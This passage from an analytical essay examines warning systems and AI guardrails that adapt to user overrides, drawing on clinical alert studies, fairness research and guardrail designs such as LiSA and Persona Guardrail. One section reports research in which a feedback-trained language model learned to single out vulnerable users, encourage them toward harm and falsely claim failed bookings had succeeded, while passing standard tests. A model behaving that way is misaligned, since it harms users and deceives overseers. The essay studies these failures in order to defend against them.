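Real records can be just as lopsided. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 such alerts that 584 prescribers received over three years. Almost half of the alerts went to 40 people, who overrode 90.5% of them. The other 544 prescribers overrode 70% on average. The override rate across all alerts was 78.2%. If the two group figures are averages across people, weighting each prescriber equally would give about 71%.

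In one emergency department, trainees supplied most of the responses. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* compares residents, who are doctors training in a specialty, with fellows, who are in further training, and with senior faculty:

| | Alerts received | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 93,022 | 64.2% |
| Fellows | 8,174 | 61.1% |
| Faculty | 1,691 | 55.9% |

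After adjustment for other factors, the faculty's odds of overriding an alert were 27% lower than the residents'. But residents received 90% of the alerts, so the pooled override rate of 63.8% is close to the residents' own rate. A system that learned from this log would mostly learn the residents' habits.

The difference in override rates between senior and junior doctors can also grow. At the Seoul hospital that Cha and colleagues followed for 18 months, override rates rose more among fellows and trainees than among faculty. But the review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two university hospitals that found no significant difference between physicians in training and residents. Doctors there overrode about 93% of all alerts, which left little room for a difference.

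Seniority isn't a reliable guide to whose overrides are right either. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, reviewed responses to the most serious alerts at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Residents' odds of responding appropriately to an allergy alert were about five times those of other prescribers, but their odds for drug interaction alerts were 13% lower. The allergy figure is rough because there were only 217 allergy alerts. The paper also reports that fellows did better on dose alerts, but the confidence interval for that result is consistent with no difference. A system that gave senior doctors' overrides more weight might learn better rules for interactions but worse ones for allergies.

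These studies show that groups of doctors often respond differently to warnings. None tested a system that learned from overrides, so they don't show that such a system left any group worse protected.

### A personal rule for each user

With personalised learning, experts can't outvote novices, but the people who override the most lose the most warnings.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 drug interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each provider and judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate. Of the 62 providers, 37 had made at least three inappropriate overrides. The hospitals had already tuned these alerts to reduce false alarms.

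People differed even within this group. Reviewers judged 44% of the men's overrides inappropriate, compared with 24% of the women's. When an override was appropriate, staff physicians did what they had said they would do in 67 of 143 cases (47%), compared with 147 of 195 (75%) for everyone else. The researchers examined sex, age and role one at a time, so differences in patients or jobs could explain some of this.

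A rule based on each person's override rate would hide alerts from these 62 providers first. In about a third of the sampled cases, it would have hidden an alert that the provider should have heeded. The study had no comparison group of people who rarely override, so it can't show that frequent overriders have worse judgement. Some people override often because their careful work leaves few real dangers to warn about.

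A threshold that hides alerts from frequent overriders also affects people who still heed a few. Supporters of tuning can reply that frequent overriders would have dismissed the alerts anyway, but that is true only of someone who overrides everything. Suppose two doctors each see 100 alerts, of which 10 are correct. One heeds 15 alerts, including 9 of the correct ones. The other heeds only 4, all of them correct. If the system hides alerts from anyone who overrides more than 95% of them, the first doctor keeps the alerts and still misses one real danger, while the second loses them and misses 10 instead of 6. The alerts stay hidden even if the second doctor later becomes more careful or moves to an unfamiliar ward.

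A model described as personal can also rely on other people's habits. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* calls its Taiwanese model personalised for each physician, but the model has no information about a physician's age or experience and can identify only the physicians in its training data. For a newly hired doctor, it would have to use the department, the drug and the diagnosis, so its predictions would depend mainly on what colleagues had done in similar cases. Part of Wu and colleagues' permission model bases its predictions on similar users, which has the same weakness for anyone who is unlike the others.

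### Warnings that people don't understand

Some people dismiss a warning because they can't tell what it means. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, five of whom had Down syndrome, used email, an image-sharing website and a weather app. While they worked, they saw ordinary security and privacy notifications, such as spam banners, cookie requests and a warning about a dangerous download.

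Participants often hesitated or avoided a notification because they were unsure what would happen next. One let the download warning disappear because she didn't know what clicking it would do. Three thought of food when they read the word "cookies". Others understood a warning at once, or dismissed it without much interest. One clicked a link in a simulated phishing email.

Avoidance kept most participants away from dangerous links, but some notifications protect people only if they act. An alert about a suspicious login is useless to someone who is afraid to press "secure your account". Johnson and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty from fatigue. They suggest that changing a warning's appearance may help people who are tired of it, while people who are unsure need help deciding.

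A browser's log would probably not show whether someone ignored a warning out of preference or because they needed a clearer explanation. If the browser adapted to ignored warnings, it might make them less conspicuous for the people who needed that explanation. The log may also reflect more than one person's judgment, since several participants asked a parent or another trusted person before acting. The study was small, had no comparison group, and did not test an adaptive system, but it suggests that designers can easily mistake confusion for a preference.

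### When someone else bears the harm

A doctor who clicks past a drug alert saves a few seconds, but the patient bears the risk of taking the drug. Similarly, a developer who approves an AI agent's command may put colleagues' files or customers' data at risk. Even a model that predicts the doctor's responses to alerts perfectly has learned only what the doctor will tolerate. If the system sets separate alert rules for each doctor, two patients with the same risk can get different protection depending on which doctor they see.

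This would be especially unfair if clinicians responded less to alerts about some groups of patients. In *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice*, Leitch, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied 1,611 alerts about ten kinds of medication risk. Clinicians took action after 54.9% of alerts about men and 45.6% of those about women. The odds of action were 24% lower for women after the team adjusted for age, ethnicity, deprivation and illness. The odds were 12% lower for Māori and Pasifika patients than for patients of European descent, but these estimates are too uncertain to show a real difference.

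The team analysed all ten kinds of alert together, including two that appeared only for women and girls. These two concerned valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm an unborn child, and clinicians acted on just 111 of the 341 alerts. They acted on 347 of the other 663 alerts about women, or 52.3%, which is close to the figure for men. This comparison, calculated from the study's counts, doesn't adjust for patients' age or illness, but it suggests that much of the gap between women and men came from which alerts women received.

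The same figures show how an adaptive system could treat patients unequally even if clinicians didn't. Apart from an alert that appeared only four times, clinicians acted least on the two valproate alerts, which appear only for women and girls. A system that dropped the two common alerts clinicians acted on least would therefore have removed warnings only for these patients.

A much larger study also found bigger differences in the alerts than in the responses. In the preprint *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.85 million primary care alerts at a New York health system. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of them. After adjusting for the alert and the clinician, the team found no statistically reliable link between a patient's race or ethnicity and the clinician's response.

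But different groups received different alerts. Relative to preventive care alerts, Black patients received less than half as many medication alerts as comparable white patients, and about two and a half times as many alerts about social circumstances, such as housing or income. Clinicians were less likely to act on the social alerts than on the preventive ones. A system that suppressed the types of alert that clinicians acted on least would therefore remove more alerts for some groups than for others. Some of the differences in alerts have medical reasons. For instance, women need screening that men don't.

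In the preprint's abstract, Viswanadham and colleagues make the stronger claim that clinicians may respond differently because of who the patient is. The adjusted results don't support this for race. One of the estimates behind the paper's wider analysis is an odds ratio of about 10²⁸, which they say may reflect an unstable model. Like the New Zealand researchers, they did not test an adaptive system or measure patients' health.

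### How retraining can drive out a minority

As with the policing software, a small difference between groups of users can grow. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services, such as speech recognisers, that retrain on data from their current users. People whom the service suits badly tend to leave, so the next version has less data about people like them. For each group, the paper's model is

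users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's average error rises. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all users, so a larger group has more influence.

The paper's simplest example can be recast as a setting for how often to warn, from −1 (rarely) to 1 (often). One group wants −1 and the other wants 1. A user's error is the squared distance between the setting and what that user wants, and the share of users who stay is e^(−error). If the groups are equal, training sets it to 0, which suits both equally. Suppose 316 new users of each kind join every round, just enough to keep the service at 1,000 users when the groups are equal, but chance has made one group slightly larger.

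| | Want few warnings | Want many warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Users now | 550 | 450 |
| Error at the new setting of −0.1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Share who stay | 44.5% | 29.8% |
| Users next round | 561 | 450 |

The next training moves the setting to −0.11, which suits the smaller group even less. According to the paper's analysis, the drift ends only when the setting is exactly what one group wants. In a more realistic simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy, but after 500 rounds almost all the data came from one of them.

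This happens only if improving the service for one group makes it enough worse for another, and users are sensitive enough to errors that they leave.

The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst mix of users within a set distance of the real one. In practice, it replaces the average error with a different penalty:

penalty = average of (error − cut-off)², where any error below the cut-off counts as zero

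Robust training leaves people whom the model already serves well out of the calculation, so the worst-served people dominate it. The designer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but must choose the size of the smallest group to protect. The method gives an upper limit on the average error of any group at least that large. In an example where one group made up 90% of the users, ordinary training produced almost exactly the value that group wanted, while robust training produced a value near the midpoint. In the repeated simulation, ordinary training usually failed one group after about 300 rounds, but robust training kept its accuracy at about 80%.

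Hashimoto and colleagues also tested robust training with people. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in various proportions. Each of 1,000 online workers retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one of the systems, and the team used their ratings to simulate the effects over time. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect. The test did not track users of a real service, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialects they were copying.

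The model applies only partly to warnings, because a junior doctor can't leave the hospital's prescribing software. But once the software hides a warning, it gets no more of that doctor's responses to it, which affects the data in much the same way as if the doctor had left.

The remedy also depends on what counts as an error. If annoyance counts as error, robust training will favour the most annoyed users, who may not be the ones in most danger. Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the people it protects may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination. They also warn that an attacker can create data that looks as if it came from a badly served minority. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) and *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) propose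 other training methods that aim to protect the worst-served group without demographic labels.

### When a model learns whom to treat badly

Paying close attention to a minority's feedback can also harm that minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with the users, other language models produced the ratings, and training made well-rated answers more likely.

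In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few, whom the researchers called "gameable", rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. The model could get the highest possible reward only by treating the two groups differently. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

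Averages can hide this behaviour. If the model misbehaves only with 2% of users, the overall share of harmful conversations can't rise by more than two percentage points. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users looked no worse than the original. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. In this case the cue was the type of user, and the model learned to respond to it through training on ordinary feedback.

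The team tried adding safety examples to the training data. This improved the model's test scores but made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In a travel-booking setting, though, the model trained on the filtered data no longer learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but instead learned a subtler harmful behaviour, talking users out of booking.

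The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose which of them would reward harmful answers. It shows that training can produce this behaviour when such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that even a very small share would be enough to produce it. A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew five months later offers some evidence from a real product that users' ratings can encourage flattery. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say that the model singled out a vulnerable minority.

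The result suggests that any guardrail rewarded for user satisfaction could learn to stay silent with people who dislike warnings while still warning everyone else. An overall test would still show it warning nearly all users correctly. Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy addresses harm to a minority whose feedback gets too little weight in training. It would not prevent this problem, because gameable users are harmed when the model follows their feedback too closely, and it could make the problem worse if people who dislike warnings count as badly served.

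### Whether uniform warnings are fairer

Supporters of adaptation reply that a uniform warning is unfair too. In the pooled example, keeping the warning for everyone interrupts the experts 882 times to no effect. A uniform rule also leaves out local knowledge, such as which storage a company trusts. And the same wording doesn't protect everyone equally, as the participants who misunderstood the notifications showed.

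Showing the warning only to novices would keep 30 of the 48 heeded warnings with a tenth of the interruptions. It would lose the 18 that experts heeded, which might include the most serious cases. The system would also need to know who is an expert, and the Jeddah results suggest that this can vary by type of alert.

Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, propose varying a guardrail's strictness by how far it trusts each user. Their example is a police officer whose questions about crime an ordinary guardrail refuses, although the officer needs the answers for work. Their guardrail answers a sensitive request if the user's trust score reaches a threshold. The score runs from 0 to 1:

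trust score = w × credentials + (1 − w) × history

Outside organisations vouch for the credentials, and the weight w depends on how reliable the organisation is. For a top-ranked organisation, w is 1, so the user's own history does not affect the score.

The history part rises with safe requests and falls with unsafe ones. Leaving out an allowance for recent behaviour and a bonus for consistency, the formula is

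history = (safe requests + 1) / (safe requests + n × unsafe requests + 2)

where n sets how heavily unsafe requests count. A new user starts at 0.5. After 18 safe requests, the score is 0.95. If n is 5, one unsafe request lowers it to 0.76.

This is better evidence than an override count, because a user can't earn trust by clicking past warnings. Hu and colleagues report that their guardrail did better than existing ones in tests and met the needs of different users. The design still has several weaknesses:

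- A patient attacker can build up trust with harmless questions before asking a dangerous one.
- Specialists without top-ranked credentials may lose trust by asking the sensitive questions their work requires, since the history counts those as unsafe.
- The consistency bonus favours people whose requests stay similar, so someone who changes jobs may lose part of it.
- The credentials can include social reputation and family background. A person with the same needs and an equally good record could get less access because of their family.

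The last weakness is a group bias that the designer has written into the score, so it doesn't depend on anyone's overrides. Job-specific credentials are easier to defend, but they show only that the user has a legitimate reason to ask, and the people the answer could harm have no say in the score.

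## Designs that learn from overrides within limits

A system can learn from its users and still limit how quickly their responses change its rules. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail of this kind for AI agents that read private data and use tools. LiSA, short for Lifelong Safety Adaptation, learns from users' reports that the guardrail wrongly allowed or refused something. Clicking past a warning does not count as a report.

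### How LiSA turns reports into rules

The base guardrail is an AI model that answers "allow" or "refuse", and nobody retrains it. LiSA instead keeps a store of written rules and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt:

1. During the day, the guardrail judges requests and users report some of its mistakes.
2. At the end of the day, a larger AI model turns the new reports into at most three general rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". One rule from the tests allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as event schedules.
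3. The software merges rules with similar meanings and adds up the reports for and against each one.
4. It also groups similar past cases. If a group contains both "allow" and "refuse" answers, it writes a narrower rule for each side. One such group was about telling others which lecture a man had attended. Sharing was usually acceptable for an ordinary public lecture, but not for an event held by a fringe group with radical beliefs.
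5. When a new request arrives, the software looks up the closest rules. A general rule enters the prompt only if a lower bound on its reliability reaches a threshold. If no rule qualifies, the base guardrail decides alone.

### The lower bound on reliability

A rule with one supporting report and no contradictions has a perfect record, but one report is very little evidence. LiSA therefore works out how low the rule's true reliability could plausibly be. It begins by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s supporting reports and no contradictions, the chance that the true reliability is below x is x^(s+1). The lower bound is the x at which this chance equals a small number δ:

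lower bound = δ^(1/(s+1))

| Supporting reports, no contradictions | Lower bound at δ = 0.1 | Lower bound at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

With c contradictions, the lower bound is the δ-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + c.

Kim and colleagues set δ at 0.05 and the threshold at 0.55. With these settings, a rule with no contradictions needs five supporting reports to come into use. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven, and a rule with five contradictions needs about 15.

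A designer can set a higher threshold for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules. An "allow" rule with a threshold of 0.9 would need 28 supporting reports and no contradictions, while a "refuse" rule at 0.55 would still need only five. This would suit a system whose users approve too readily, but the team did not show that it works. Most rules that survived in its simulations had such high lower bounds that testing different thresholds would have revealed little.

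The default setting gives only a weak guarantee. Kim and colleagues prove that a general rule in use has an expected error rate of at most (1 − threshold) + δ, which is 50% at the default setting. Under the same assumptions, a rule with five supporting reports and no contradictions has an expected error rate of about 14%.

The counts for a new rule can also include reports unrelated to it, because every report in that day's batch with the same label counts as support. If users report seven wrongful refusals and one wrongful approval in a day, any "allow" rule written from that batch starts with seven supporting reports and one contradiction, which is about enough to bring it into use at once.

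### Tests with clean and flipped reports

The team tested LiSA on two sets of privacy decisions and one set of requests to AI agents, some of them harmful. In the privacy tests, the guardrail classified 50 requests a day for ten simulated days. In the agent test, it classified 60 a day for five days. After each day, the learning systems received the correct answer for every request they had misclassified. The researchers then scored the systems on separate cases, using F1 averaged over the two possible answers.

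In some runs, the researchers flipped 20% of the reported labels, so that those reports endorsed the guardrail's mistakes. These are the final scores, averaged over the three tests:

| | Correct reports | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Base guardrail, no learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looking up similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| General rules only, no threshold | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without its threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
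| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

With correct reports, the threshold made almost no difference to the average score, and most of LiSA's advantage came from the narrower rules. With flipped labels, the threshold raised the score by about six points. The quality of the rule-writing also mattered. When a smaller AI model wrote the rules from correct reports, LiSA scored 0.915, slightly below its score with flipped labels.

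### Random mistakes and shared habits

The flips were random, with each reported label equally likely to be wrong regardless of the others. Correct labels mostly outvote random mistakes, but if users share a habit of approving, their mistakes will tend to agree, and the lower bound counts agreement as reliability.

Suppose users send 100 reports about each of five kinds of action, all of which the guardrail should refuse. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, each kind gets about 80 "refuse" reports and 20 "allow" reports. An "allow" rule for any of them has a lower bound of about 0.14, so LiSA keeps it out of the prompt. Now suppose users label four kinds correctly but habitually approve the fifth. The share of wrong labels is still 20%, but the fifth kind has 100 "allow" reports and no "refuse" reports, so its "allow" rule has a lower bound of 0.97.

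Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands suggests how strong such a habit can be. If a designer counted the testers' answers as reports, 910 would support an "allow" rule for those commands and 143 would contradict it. The rule's lower bound would be about 0.85, well above LiSA's threshold.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, which their simulation doesn't cover. The simulation also supplied a report for every mistake, whereas real users notice wrongful refusals more readily than wrongful approvals. Real reports would therefore favour "allow" rules, and a harmful "allow" rule might never get the contradicting reports needed to remove it.

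The narrower rules are another weakness because they have no threshold. One wrong "allow" report among similar "refuse" cases is enough to create a narrow "allow" rule. LiSA displays the counts for and against the rule but leaves their weighting to the AI model. Raising the threshold for general "allow" rules wouldn't affect the narrow ones.

### People between the report and the rule

Someone who doesn't share the users' habit can check a proposed change before it becomes a rule. Two companies have described production systems that work this way.

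*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-evolving guardrail from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company. The guardrail is a small AI model that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Evidence of its failures comes from customers and from the company's own attack tests. Software also looks for live conversations unlike anything in the training data, and passes on a group of similar ones once it reaches 30.

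Security staff then decide whether the failure is real and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. AI models then write about 4,000 new training examples, which are checked for wrong labels and gaps. The current guardrail classifies each example eight times. The software keeps every example with at least one wrong or uncertain result, but only some of the easy ones. It then trains a new version of the guardrail on these examples and those from earlier rounds. Staff confirm the evidence at the start, so an error in their initial examples could spread to thousands of training examples.

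*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that keeps a separate list of permitted requests and replies for each customer-facing agent. Reviewed errors, new attacks or changes in traffic can prompt an investigation, but they never change an active list automatically. An AI model proposes changes to a draft, and the team tests the draft on examples that weren't used to produce the proposal. A person must approve every change before it goes live. The new list first runs in shadow mode, in which the software records its decisions without acting on them, and then on a limited share of traffic. If it performs badly, the team restores the old list.

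| | Sangfor's guardrail | Persona Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| What people confirm | The failure, before training | Disputed labels, and every change before release |
| What changes | The AI model | The written lists |
| Tests before release | F1 of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Preset standards on three sets of examples, then shadow mode and limited release |
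| Reported production result | 14 of 15 new threats handled between April and June 2026 | Under 1% of legitimate interactions blocked and under 2% of forbidden ones allowed |

Sangfor's process took 16 to 24 hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. On six new threats, F1 scores ranged from 22 to 84 before retraining and from 96 to 99 after, while scores on general safety tests changed little. The highest starting score, 84, was for harmful requests framed as role-play. The old guardrail caught 97% of these but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests. After retraining, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked only 2% of the harmless ones. The process could not handle one threat, an attack in a language with little training data.

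Pal and colleagues also report results on a benchmark of 2,180 messages. The main results exclude messages that mix permitted and forbidden requests. With only a general description of each agent, the guardrail allowed 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked, and its overall accuracy was 85.7%. A written list of permitted requests reduced wrongful approvals to 9.9%. One revision based on the guardrail's mistakes then reduced them to 4.7% and raised accuracy to 95.9%. The guardrail blocked fewer than 4% of legitimate messages throughout. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing the list, though learning from mistakes about halved the remaining wrongful approvals.

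These are the companies' own results, and neither shows how much the human check contributed. The closest evidence is Sangfor's comparison with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when software detects unusual prompts. AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two kinds of misinformation that Sangfor's staff had confirmed as failures, because nothing in the wording looked unusual.

*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automatic alternative. The software looks for conversations that a general safety check flags but the specialised rules miss. It then revises the rules, and accepts a revision only if F1 on separate test cases doesn't fall. In a test on conversations from an unfamiliar subject, F1 rose by 7 points from 86%. But a dangerous request that the general check also misses never prompts a revision. An average score can also hold steady while a rare, serious kind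 of mistake becomes more common.

People sometimes give a guardrail false feedback on purpose, which is one reason Ming and colleagues keep the human check and Pal and colleagues limit how many examples come from any one source.

### Chrome and refusal by default

Nobody could review every change in a product as widely used as Chrome. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues recorded more than 800 million responses to its notification prompts over ten days in March 2020 (*“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*). Users granted 10% of requests on desktop and 21% on Android.

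Chrome can learn from refusals automatically because refusal is the default, so a prompt that it wrongly makes quieter gives the site no access.

In a test with more than 40 million users, the quieter prompt cut the number of requests people had to deny or dismiss by up to 30%. The share of requests that users granted fell by less than 5%. On desktop it fell by 3.7%, so if users normally grant one request in ten, they would grant about four fewer per 1,000 requests.

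The trained model that Harbach and colleagues describe greatly extended this system. The first of the two original automatic rules had affected only 1–3% of requests, and the second had affected 14% of users. In June 2023, 43% of notification requests were candidates for the model, and Chrome made 96% of those quieter. When the model predicted that a user was very unlikely to grant a request, it was right more than 99% of the time.

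The quiet prompt may have inflated this accuracy figure. In a survey of 13,100 Chrome users, 51% said they hadn't noticed the prompt, so some people who didn't grant permission may never have known that a site had asked. If the evaluation counted these cases as correct predictions, the prompt itself helped cause some of the outcomes counted as correct.

Chrome partly protects against this by including only full-size prompts in the record of a user's past answers that it gives the model, so overlooking a quiet prompt doesn't count as another refusal. Users can also turn quiet prompts off in the settings, according to the Chromium Blog. In a survey, 84% of users rated the quieter prompts at least moderately helpful, while 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about them.

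An AI agent could learn in the same way to refuse more often where a refusal does little harm, but it would need stronger evidence before it stopped asking about dangerous actions.

### Exceptions that expire

Expiry limits how long a hasty approval lasts and removes permissions that people have forgotten. Chrome applies it to notification, camera and location permissions for sites that a user hasn't interacted with recently. According to Android Authority's *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications* (2025), users can restore a permission or switch the feature off. Android Authority (2026) reported that by August 2026 Chrome could also withdraw permissions from abusive sites, even ones that people still use.

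Letting permissions expire after a period without use doesn't help with one that someone uses every day. A developer who has allowed `npm test` may run it constantly while the script behind it changes. For that exception, asking again when the script changes would make more sense than asking after a fixed number of days.

Making saved exceptions expire leads to more prompts. A developer with 60 exceptions that each last 30 days would have to renew about two a day. If the developer renews them without checking them, expiry adds interruptions but very little protection.

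Old evidence can also keep a rule in force after conditions change. One of LiSA's general rules had 170 supporting reports and 2 contradictions. If circumstances changed and every new report contradicted the rule, its lower bound would not fall below 0.55 until more than 100 had arrived. Giving recent reports more weight would remove such a rule sooner, but would also let a short run of bad reports sway the system more easily.

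### Showing hidden warnings again

How much a system learns by occasionally showing a hidden warning depends on how common the danger is. If 2% of actions are harmful, the system needs to re-display about 150 warnings for a 95% chance that at least one is for a harmful action. If 0.1% are harmful, it needs about 3,000 for the same chance. At a re-display rate of 5%, that would take 60,000 actions, and the system would also need a way to identify which were harmful.

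Re-displaying a warning therefore suits dangers that are fairly common and not too severe. Its main drawback is false alarms, which may also teach users to dismiss the warning again.

Shadow mode can collect some of the same evidence without interrupting anyone. Pal and colleagues use it for new rules, but a hospital or software company could also keep a retired warning running silently and record when it would have appeared. Staff could then compare those cases with later injuries or damage. They wouldn't learn whether users would have heeded the warning, and the warning wouldn't protect anyone while it ran silently.

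### Fixed rules for severe harm

Re-display is a poor safeguard against a rare disaster, because the system may learn about the disaster only by letting it happen. LiSA's thresholds don't solve this, since they depend on whether a rule recommends "allow" or "refuse", not on how bad a mistake would be. A fixed rule, like the one Claude Code's auto mode has for data exfiltration, stays in place no matter how many people override it.

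A fixed warning is weaker than a fixed block because users can still click past it. Clinicians did so at the hospital that let them override its former "hard stops". A block would have stopped those orders, including any that were justified.

In Persona Guardrail's benchmark, adding a list of forbidden requests to the revised list of permitted ones reduced the share of forbidden messages approved from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. If legitimate messages outnumbered forbidden ones 100 to 1, about 170 more legitimate messages would be blocked for each additional forbidden one stopped. That may be worthwhile to prevent a database from being wiped, but not to prevent an off-topic question from being answered.

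Fixed blocks should therefore be few and specific. If they stop too much ordinary work, people may switch to a mode or product without them. Someone also needs the authority to change mistaken blocks. A person can still get around a mistaken block by carrying out the action outside the agent, but this takes more time.

### Audits against outcomes

An audit can find errors that users' responses don't reveal. Pal and colleagues note that the share of messages a guardrail allows or blocks is not enough alone to determine how many of those decisions were wrong. For messages without known labels, a stronger AI model judges each one without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

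The agreements are worth checking because two AI models can make the same mistake. If they agree on 9,500 of 10,000 messages and 1% of those agreements are wrong, checking only the disagreements would miss 95 errors. A random sample of 300 agreements would include about three of these errors, enough to show that the problem exists but not to measure it precisely.

This kind of audit measures whether a decision followed the agent's rules, not whether a permitted action later caused harm. To find that out, staff have to check patients' records or what an agent's command changed. Some harms appear long after the decision or leave no record.

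Audits also require staff to read material that may be private. Persona Guardrail's routine monitoring doesn't include the text of conversations. When reviewers need the text, the team takes a sample, removes unnecessary details, limits access and deletes the copies after a set period. These steps protect users but may remove context that a reviewer needs to judge whether an action was harmful.

### Results for each group of users

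A system can perform well on average and still protect a small group poorly, as with the simulated therapist that encouraged harmful behaviour in 2% of its users. Reporting missed dangers and unnecessary warnings separately for each group makes this visible. Depending on the system, the groups might be junior and senior doctors, patients of different sexes or ages, or new and experienced developers.

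Overall accuracy can also hide which types of danger a safeguard misses. In Persona Guardrail's benchmark, a list of forbidden requests used alone had an overall accuracy of 71.2%. It caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of requests outside the agent's purpose.

Catch rates measured in small groups are uncertain. If testers plant 50 dangerous actions among a group's requests and its members stop half of them, the group's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 1,000 planted actions, the range narrows to 47–53%. A company may have to combine several months of results for a small group, and the warning could protect that group poorly during those months.

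The company also has to know who belongs to each group, which can conflict with privacy. Harbach and colleagues had Chrome round each person's past response rates and group the number of prompts into ranges before the data left the user's device. This reduced the chance that a set of data would be unique to one user from 2.5% to 0.2%, and left more than 99% of the model's choices unchanged. But less detailed data also makes it harder to check whether particular groups are missing requests they would have wanted to see. A separate study of volunteers who agree to share more about themselves could help with this, although volunteers may differ from other users.
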